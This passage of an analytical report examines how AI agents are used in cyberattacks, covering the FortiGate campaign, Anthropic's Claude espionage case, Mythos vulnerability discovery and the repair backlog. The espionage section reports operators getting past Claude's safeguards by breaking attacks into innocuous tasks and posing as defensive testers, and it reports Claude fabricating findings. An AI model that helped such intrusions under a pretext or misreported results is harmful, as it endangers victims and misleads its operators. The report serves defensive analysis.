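| Wrong settings | Nothing that is clearly a setting and nothing else, though several entries below could result from one | The owner |
| Published flaws with a patch | No named product and no CVE number | The owner, by installing the patch |
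| Undiscovered errors of a familiar type in an organisation's own software | Ten entries, among them missing or faulty login checks, pages that give one user another's records, and forms that treat a visitor's text as a command | The organisation or its contractor, after finding the error |
| Unknown flaws in widely used products | No named product | The maker |
| Stolen credentials, or trust in a supplier or person | Stolen VPN settings and leaked passwords, a supplier's stolen credentials, and access through a partner's cloud account | The owner in part, and the supplier |

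The ten entries about web applications are the doubtful ones, because the same error in a widely sold product may well have a CVE number and a patch. The best reason to assign most of them to organisations' own software is that, according to the FBI, ARTEX excels at finding peripheral systems that get less attention than flagship ones. These include supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support tools and applications built by individual business units. Most such systems get no updates from an outside maker.

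The Swiss NCSC gave passwords and known vulnerabilities as its examples. The FBI's list also includes passwords, but it consists mostly of errors that the owner probably had not noticed, and the remaining entries concern credentials and trust. A company could have installed every available update and still have been open to most of what is on the list.

Ten of the table's fifteen entries may not represent two-thirds of break-ins, because the FBI gave no frequencies. A technique seen once takes up as much room as one that worked 500 times, so weak administrator passwords might account for most of the victims. The number of entries also depends on how finely specialists divide techniques, and they have many names for errors in web applications but only a few for bad passwords. The table lists no published flaws, but it would be odd if attackers had ignored them, and American officials still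 put prompt patching near the top of their advice.

The list also leaves out how long each flaw had existed and whether the owner had been told of it. It does show that attackers using ARTEX have used more than one method to get in through flaws for which no vendor update would normally exist.

Stolen credentials may be growing in importance because these tools rely on language models, which cost money to run, and an attacker using a stolen account leaves the victim with the bill. Amazon, whose findings Greig reported alongside the FBI's alert, described groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale, then used the stolen access to power the search for more.

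### CISA's claim that the vulnerabilities have not changed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has come closer than any other office to stating the measured view. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), issued at the turn of the month, states that such tools do not change attackers' techniques "or the vulnerabilities they target". The tools add speed and scale, so attackers reach more organisations and try more kinds of attack paths.

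CISA had firsthand knowledge of the attacks because it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were involved. Greig also cites security firms that told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The increase fits CISA's point about scale, although the firms were counting breaches of every kind.

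The claim is compatible with the FBI's list, though it seems to contradict it, because "vulnerabilities" can mean either types of flaw or particular flaws. Every type on the list is old. Programmers have warned each other for decades, for example, about forms that treat a visitor's text as a command. If CISA meant types, the list fully supports the claim. But a security team has to repair particular flaws, such as a fault in the code of a booking page, and it cannot repair one that nobody knows about. The missing check at the dental practice is such a flaw. Its type is one of the FBI's fifteen entries, a page that gives one user another's records, but the dentist in the example did not know the flaw was there.

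CISA's sentence is probably false if it is read as a claim about particular flaws. A skilled human intruder has limited time and will attack a bank's main website before its loan brokers' portal from 2014. The portal may have been full of holes all along but stayed safe because no skilled intruder bothered with it. If an agent can examine the portal for very little money, those holes start to matter. CISA partly concedes this when it mentions a greater variety of attack paths.

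One of these tools may also have been used against more than neglected systems. In late November Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, another framework on CISA's list, to discover an unknown flaw while breaching several Asian universities. Human attackers find unknown flaws too, so this would not refute CISA's claim about techniques. But a defence that relies on published flaws would be poorly suited to such an attack.

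Defenders of the empirical reading can still reply that owners could have found these flaws first with the same tool, since ARTEX's code is easy to get. This seems fair for a bank with its own security staff, and the South Korean regulators appear to have taken a similar view of the firms they reviewed.

It works less well further down. The owner has to know that the 2014 portal exists, which is hard in a large organisation, and then has to find somebody who can still repair it. The dentist would need to have heard of ARTEX and be willing to run such a tool on live patient records. No ConnectWise customer could have tested the backup service without the company's permission.

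## Two earlier campaigns run with AI

In early 2026, months before ARTEX became known, an attacker of modest skill got into more than 600 firewalls by trying common passwords. Of the documented cases, this one fits Schütz's argument best, and investigators know how the attacker got in because they found the attacker's notes. An espionage campaign from September 2025 is more famous but harder to use as evidence, because Anthropic, whose model carried out most of it, has said very little about how the spies got in.

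### The FortiGate firewalls

A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The American company Fortinet sells firewalls called FortiGate, which administrators manage through a login page. Some owners leave that page open to the internet, which lets administrators log in from home but also lets anyone else try passwords.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker compromised over 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably motivated by money. The attacker scanned for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password. AWS did not observe the attacker using any flaw in the FortiGate software.

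A fully updated FortiGate with a weak password was therefore as exposed as an unpatched one. No patch would have kept this attacker out, although AWS puts patching first in its list of defensive fundamentals. A better password, a second login step or taking the page off the internet would have done so. The owners could have checked all this themselves, and most had presumably had months or years to do it. Both the empirical reading and the feasibility premise hold here.

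There may be some exceptions. AWS found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to managed service providers, whose customers may never have seen the passwords on their own firewalls.

The 600 devices are closer to one piece of evidence that AI attackers get in through known weaknesses than to 600, because a single attacker decided to look for weak passwords and so found them. AWS does not say how many devices the attacker tried and failed to breach.

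### Inside the victims' networks

Each firewall's configuration file contained VPN users' passwords in recoverable form and a map of the network behind it. The attacker logged in with the passwords and then targeted Active Directory, the system where many organisations keep their Windows accounts. In several networks the attacker copied the entire credential database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which suggested to AWS that ransomware might follow, since a victim without backups is more likely to pay.

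Patching did matter at this stage. The attacker's notes mention several published flaws, with catalogue numbers from 2019 to 2024, and record repeated failures. Some targets had installed the patch, while others had closed the necessary connection or ran versions without the flaw. The attacker judged one organisation's key systems "well-protected" and found no way to exploit them. But AWS counts that organisation as a confirmed victim, so its good maintenance limited the damage without preventing the break-in.

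When a target was difficult, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. AWS rates the attacker's ability as low to medium. AI models wrote the programs and the attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates, but the attacker could not fix failed exploits or improvise when a network differed from the plan. At one point the attacker gave a model the full layout of an active victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further.

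AWS did not name the models, but Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices* reports that outside researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek. The attacker built a program called ARXON, unrelated to ARTEX, to pass information from victims' networks to the models and collect plans and ranked targets from them. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, a companion program handled the connections and scanning, and one run processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. The security site Assured (2026) gives matching figures.

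Those targets number about four times the compromised devices that AWS counted, although each run started from a FortiGate configuration. The attacker may have obtained some configurations elsewhere, or AWS may have counted only the devices it could confirm. The attacker did not necessarily enter every network on the target list.

The language models seem to have mattered most after the break-in. Trying common passwords on thousands of login pages takes a fairly simple script, and criminals were doing it long before AI could write the script. The campaign is therefore an imperfect test of a claim about AI agents, though a weak firewall password puts its owner at risk whether or not the attacker uses AI.

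### CyberStrikeAI on the attacker's server

AWS published the address of a server that the attacker had used. The security company Team Cymru checked the address in its own scan data and found that the server was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source offensive framework that connects AI agents to more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* also describes traffic between this server and FortiGate devices. Nine months later, the Swiss NCSC named both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX in its notice.

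The attacker clearly had access to CyberStrikeAI, but this doesn't show that they used the framework to break into any of the 600 firewalls. AWS describes the attacker's custom programs at length but never mentions CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru last saw it on the server on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended.

A developer using the name Ed1s0nZ first published the framework on 8 November 2025, and Team Cymru saw it at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Sixteen of these were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. The one the FortiGate attacker used was in Switzerland, which shows only where somebody had rented a machine.

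Team Cymru believes Ed1s0nZ has some ties to the Chinese government. The developer had submitted the tool to a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for China's security ministry and army. Ed1s0nZ had also displayed, and later removed, an award from a national vulnerability database that the ministry oversees. These links are suggestive but weak evidence about who uses the tool, and its best-known user so far is a Russian-speaking criminal.

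### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations chosen for their intelligence value. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

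The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, none of which looked harmful by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the move from survey to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

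Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure depends heavily on how work is counted, because checking hundreds of services takes many more steps than deciding to attack a particular ministry. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing the attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

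At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. The estimate appears in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and put its own programming effort into connecting them to Claude. The model also made mistakes. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which used up some of the time they had saved.

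Anthropic gives few details about how the attackers got in. Its worked example involves a familiar type of web flaw that lets outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf. Anthropic does not say whether the flaw was in a product with an available patch or in the victim's own code. It says that Claude "discovered" vulnerabilities, but this could mean finding an unknown error or noticing that a target had not installed an existing update.

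Graham testified that the campaign used existing methods and produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. His testimony does not establish whether the victims could have known about their flaws. The example does not clearly fit any one of the six kinds of flaw. Anthropic did not publish a list of how the group entered the other organisations or explain why most of the attempts failed. Good defences may have stopped those attempts, or Claude may have tried to use credentials that didn't exist.

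### Criticism of Anthropic's report

The report drew criticism almost immediately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace such as a server address or a malicious file's fingerprint that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning that AI companies were using the incident to get rules that favoured them. Meta, as a competitor, had its own interest in those rules.

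Other critics doubted that the model had done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that Anthropic had played down the human contribution. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds two objections: the agents of the time could not perform such feats, and a few successes among dozens of attempts were poor evidence of a dangerous new capability.

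The doubt about what agents can do is much less convincing now that Microsoft, the FBI and CISA have described AI-run attacks from their own investigations. The low success rate was never a strong objection either, because a spy service would probably be satisfied with getting into four important organisations using one operator's labour.

The complaint about evidence is stronger. Outsiders could not check the central claims from what Anthropic had published, and one of those claims was wrong. The announcement was largely about speed, and its summary of 13 November put the peak at thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least a hundred times slower.

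Graham's testimony contains a partial reply. Graham said Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI laboratories. It had also notified the affected organisations. This helped the partners and the known victims, but a company outside those groups still had no indicators to search its logs for. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several later operations, which suggests it had come to see some value in publishing them.

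### Speed and scale without new methods

The FortiGate campaign lasted 39 days and averaged about 15 compromised devices a day, which is not an astonishing pace for automated password guessing. AI extended the attacker's reach, letting someone who could not debug a failed exploit work through the internal networks of organisations on several continents. The espionage group was much more capable and chose its victims carefully. It used AI mainly to save skilled labour, which let it attack many targets at once.

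Later work at Anthropic supports the view that the spies' methods were unremarkable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other attackers whose accounts Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of attackers the paper rated medium risk. The paper still gave the group the maximum risk score, because it used an agent to link the techniques and act on the results.

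Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the same congressional hearing that AI's most immediate effect was to reduce the time, cost and skill that attacks require, not to create entirely new threats. This agrees with CISA's later position. But Coates used Anthropic's report as his main example, so his testimony should not count as an independent source on the espionage campaign.

Both companies also had something to sell. AWS ends its account with a list of its security products, and Anthropic advises security teams to experiment with AI for defence. A report that a model can do the work of ten hackers embarrasses the company that made it, but also advertises the model. This is a reason to look closely at the more impressive numbers, though it does not make them false. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is easier to believe because it does not help sell Claude.

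Anthropic can observe requests to Claude, but it does not see everything in a victim's network or what the same attackers do with another model. The evidence in the FortiGate case is stronger because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. Several groups of researchers could examine the operation, and Team Cymru could compare AWS's findings with its own traffic records. However, the statement that the attacker used no FortiGate flaw comes from AWS, and it means only that AWS saw no sign that the attacker used one.

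### Attackers' tools and models since then

The spies of 2025 had to build their own framework, but attackers can now download one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, found that the spies' way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, partly through public frameworks such as PentAGI. Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles in November, far more than Team Cymru's count of 21 CyberStrikeAI addresses in February, though the tools differ and the counts are not directly comparable.

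Attackers were stealing access to AI models before ARTEX appeared. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political organisations and their suppliers with stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the activity look like the legitimate owner's, so banning suspicious accounts is less effective.

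Anthropic describes the attacks in its September report as familiar, with attackers using methods such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. This supports the empirical reading because the attacks came from several unrelated groups. However, Anthropic selected the cases for being notable or novel, so they are not a representative sample. They also include exceptions. The activist entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and another group used Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock.

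Researchers disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* finds that novices using AI produce malicious tools of limited capability, while experts achieve far more. The FortiGate attacker fits the Talos account, at least up to February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes attackers' gains in late 2025 as productivity gains.

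Attackers are putting AI to more serious use, though how fast this is happening is uncertain. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain some of the increase, and the scoring system is Anthropic's own. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most attackers still used it for preparation, such as writing malware.

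Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, so the intrusions in its September report used less powerful Claude models. Attackers using ARTEX often choose Chinese models instead. Attackers evidently do not need access to the strongest model to run a damaging campaign.

The FortiGate attacker tended to leave when the first plan failed. That finding, from February, was encouraging but may already be out of date, because the agents described in the NCSC's notice switch to another method.

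## AI systems that find unknown flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Schütz's statement still holds, but the interpretation that AI only speeds up the use of known weaknesses, which seemed fairly sound two years earlier, is now harder to defend.

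### The GPT-4 experiment of 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws that others had already found and published, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. All were in open-source software, because the researchers had to rebuild each vulnerable system in an isolated environment. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4, connected by 91 lines of code to a web browser, a terminal, a search engine and a few other tools.

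The GPT-4 agent got five attempts at each of 15 flaws. With the catalogue's descriptions, it exploited 13 of them (87%) at least once, although a single attempt worked only 40% of the time. Nine other models and two open-source scanning tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 (7%).

Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 systems, so it was better at finding flaws than the drop suggests. It exploited only one of the five, so the description probably helped with the attack as well as the search. On those numbers, an agent could attack little that had not already been announced, which is close to the gloss. The agent could also search the web, and may sometimes have found a fuller account of a flaw than the catalogue's. Memory explains less of the result, because 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training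 data ended.

The same group later tested teams of agents, again using published flaws and withholding the descriptions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the teams exploited "previously unknown vulnerabilities", but these were unknown only to the agents. This is a fair test of searching, though people had already found every flaw in it.

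### Finding flaws and using them

By early 2026, models had become much better at finding flaws than at using them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. But when the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working attacks on the same task and got partial control in 29 more cases.

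Firefox's makers had already patched those flaws in the next version, so the exercise measured only exploitation. In a test closer to Schütz's case, the researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets. That is a small share, but all ten targets were fully patched, so an owner who had installed every update would still have been exposed.

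### What Mythos found

To find unknown flaws, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each read one file, identified a possible flaw, and ran the program to check whether it was real. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

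Three of the flaws became well known for their age:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine from a distance |
| FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video | 16 years | Corrupt a little memory, which would be hard to turn into an attack |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of a file server from anywhere on the internet, without a password |

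Only the FreeBSD flaw would have let an intruder in. Mythos also wrote a working attack for it, which took several hours and no human help beyond the first request.

Carlini and colleagues claim to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. The larger total is a projection from that sample, which may make the remaining reports seem more reliable than they are, because Anthropic sends its most serious-looking reports to reviewers first. Existing tools can easily confirm errors in how a program handles memory, but logic errors, such as a flaw that lets someone log in without a password, are harder to confirm, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for them.

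How often a flaw led to a working attack depended heavily on the target. Mythos found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of the machine. It also picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 published Linux flaws, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded.

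Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details. The company published digital fingerprints of some of the hidden reports so it can later prove it had them.

### The British tests

The best outside check is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute first gave Mythos puzzles in which it had to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time.

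The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, which represents an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so we can infer little from the failure about its skill with industrial equipment.

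These networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also deliberately made the networks vulnerable and given the model access. The results therefore show what an agent can do once it is inside a badly defended network, not whether it could break into a secure one.

These numbers were out of date within weeks. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that such abilities doubled every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster estimate,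 but the institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

GPT-5.5 matters here because it came from another company, so Anthropic could not keep the ability to find unknown flaws to itself by withholding Mythos from the public. By October, researchers were using OpenAI's and Google's models to find critical flaws in the web language PHP.

### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

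Anthropic did not make Mythos generally available at first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to join partial attacks into complete ones worried them most. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

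Project Glasswing's initial partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). By October the verified total was at least 129,000, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Repairs have gone much more slowly, at least where outsiders can count them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. In early November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them (0.6%) as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published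 reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is not neutral about a large supply of free findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found some of it justified and some based on a misreading. It also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The larger total of 129,000 probably includes many of these flaws, but outsiders cannot tell how many the partners have fixed.

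Still, the queue contains flaws that Anthropic and perhaps an overworked volunteer know about, but for which the organisations that run the software have no patch and usually no warning. For those organisations, the flaws might as well be unknown until somebody writes a repair or an attacker with a good enough model finds them too.

### Unknown flaws in real attacks

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop an attack on an unknown flaw. Several prominent criminal groups had planned a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing servers. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication, though they still needed a valid password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the operation before it began, and nobody has confirmed a victim. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that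 the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them and that the maker has issued a patch.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the attack. Its published evidence comes from the attackers' script, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the flaw and asked for the code. Google also argues that the programmer had written an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login check, and that language models are good at spotting such contradictions.

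Two cases described earlier are also relevant here, as is one that Google reported in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that worked without human involvement, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this happened outside the laboratory.

| Case | Was the flaw unknown? | Did AI find it? | Did attackers use it? |
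|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' planned mass attack, reported in May | Yes | Google has high confidence that AI helped | No confirmed victim |
| Activist's attacks on political websites, spring | Nobody had documented it | Probably, since the activist worked with Claude | Yes, on at least four websites |
| Asian universities, reported in late November | Yes, according to Amazon | Allegedly, with the framework Cairn | Attackers reportedly breached several universities |
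| Attacks built from patches, reported in November | No, since patches existed | The patch showed where to look | Yes |

The activist's WordPress flaw is the closest to a confirmed case, because Anthropic can observe requests to Claude, whereas Google had to infer the model's role from the style of a script. The claims about the universities are still allegations.

The broader figures support Schütz more than the news about Mythos would suggest. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributed the rise to attackers turning serious flaws into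 attacks quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of the group's analysts told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have a model compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program than to look for a new flaw.

So attackers seem to have used AI mostly on published flaws, at least up to August. That may change, because searching from scratch is getting cheaper, although reading a patch is still the cheaper method. Google's count also includes only the unknown flaws that somebody has caught. The flaws that AI finds are attractive to attackers. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. That share is partly due to selection, since the people who run these searches ask for serious flaws and report the worst first.

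### How many flaws are left?

Whether searching for flaws makes anyone safer depends on how many there are, which researchers debated long before AI could help find them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined years of vulnerability reports and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for as long as they look. If there are that many flaws, fixing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Announcing the flaw also tells attackers about it, and many owners patch late or never, so the search could do more harm than good.

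Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 7.5 years of OpenBSD. They found that reports of flaws in its oldest code did become rarer over time, so fewer were left to find. The decline was slow, with a median of at least 2.6 years before one of these old flaws was reported.

In a talk at the Black Hat conference in 2014, the security specialist Dan Geer argued that whether the US government should buy up flaws depends on how common they are. The government could offer ten times any rival bid for each flaw and publish them all, which would leave attackers with few to exploit if flaws are scarce but would waste a great deal of money if they are plentiful.

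Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation then obtained rare data on more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws from a private group's collection. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that such a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws each year, so a defender who found a flaw was unlikely to have found the one an attacker held. All the data came from one group, though, and flaws in other collections may have become public sooner.

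Mythos has given the "plentiful" side its best evidence so far. In a thousand runs on OpenBSD, whose developers are unusually careful, it produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The old flaw is in code added in 1998, so it was there for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their count didn't include it. The falling rate they measured must partly have reflected what human reviewers could notice. A program can seem to people to have few flaws left and still contain many that a better searcher would find.

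The low share of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, 4.4%, is only weak evidence that many flaws remain to be found. If few remained, searches would keep finding the same ones, but Anthropic also keeps duplicates down by sending each copy of the model to a different file.

A limited version of the "scarce" view may still be right. An attacker needs a flaw that gives useful access, and Mythos could not break into Linux remotely with any of the flaws it found. Such flaws could become rare in a few heavily searched programs even while ordinary bugs remain common, though new code will keep introducing flaws.

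RAND's 5.7% figure probably needs revising as well. It dates from when skilled people searched for flaws by hand, each in their own way. If attackers and defenders now run similar models over the same public code, they should find the same flaws more often, so each repair is more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker already knows about. Spy agencies that keep flaws secret for years and software makers that delay repairs would both be taking a bigger risk.

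### What cheap searching changes

The thousand OpenBSD runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A software company or a criminal group expecting a ransom can easily afford all thousand runs.

Attackers gain most from neglected systems such as the loan brokers' portal from 2014. Keeping source code secret protects less than it did, because Mythos can reconstruct a plausible version of it from the compiled program. Carlini and colleagues also expect defences to weaken if they only make an attack tedious, since a model can keep working through tedious steps. They expect defences that put up a hard barrier to keep their value.

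Software makers have the original source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can protect every customer with one fix. Carlini and colleagues expect these advantages to outweigh the attackers' in the end, as happened with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzing would mainly help attackers, but it is now a standard part of testing. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the transition "may be tumultuous", which is a mild warning given that tens of thousands of flaws are still listed as open.

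Searching the hypothetical dental practice's small appointment page for flaws might cost less than a check-up, but someone still has to think of doing it.

### Software with a proof

Schütz's statement implies that a system without vulnerabilities is safe, and formally verified software is the closest thing to such a system. Its developers specify exactly what the program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it, and another program checks each step of the proof. Unlike ordinary testing, the proof covers every possible input.

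The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took some 20 person-years. In a later American defence project, professional hackers got control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran seL4, but could not get from there to the parts that flew the helicopter.

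A proof holds only if its assumptions do. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor works as described, but in 2018 researchers showed with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws that common processors leak data in ways their descriptions did not mention. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) tested three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the verified parts, and none were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

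Mythos reached a similar limit in software with a weaker guarantee. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a class of errors, except in passages where the programmer turns off the protection to work directly with the hardware. Mythos found a flaw in such a passage, in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working attack.

Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so nobody will soon verify it the way Klein's group verified seL4. AI may reduce the work, since a model can write proofs and the checker will reject the bad ones. But no proof about a program stops an employee from giving away a password, and proving that a program carries out an encryption method correctly doesn't make the method itself strong.

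### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while their researchers were testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics", unlike the other flaws in this section.

Encryption and digital signatures rely on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow to reverse. In April, Mythos found several flaws in popular cryptography libraries, but those were programming mistakes that a patch can fix. If the calculation itself is easier to reverse than people thought, every program that uses the method has the same weakness, even if its programmers made no mistakes.

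The companies have not said which methods are affected, how they found the weaknesses or whether both found the same ones. They also have not said how much computing an attack would take, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the discovery is. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) treats the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is near. The companies had already told the US government about the weaknesses, and they say its 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries. The government has called for a faster move to newer methods.

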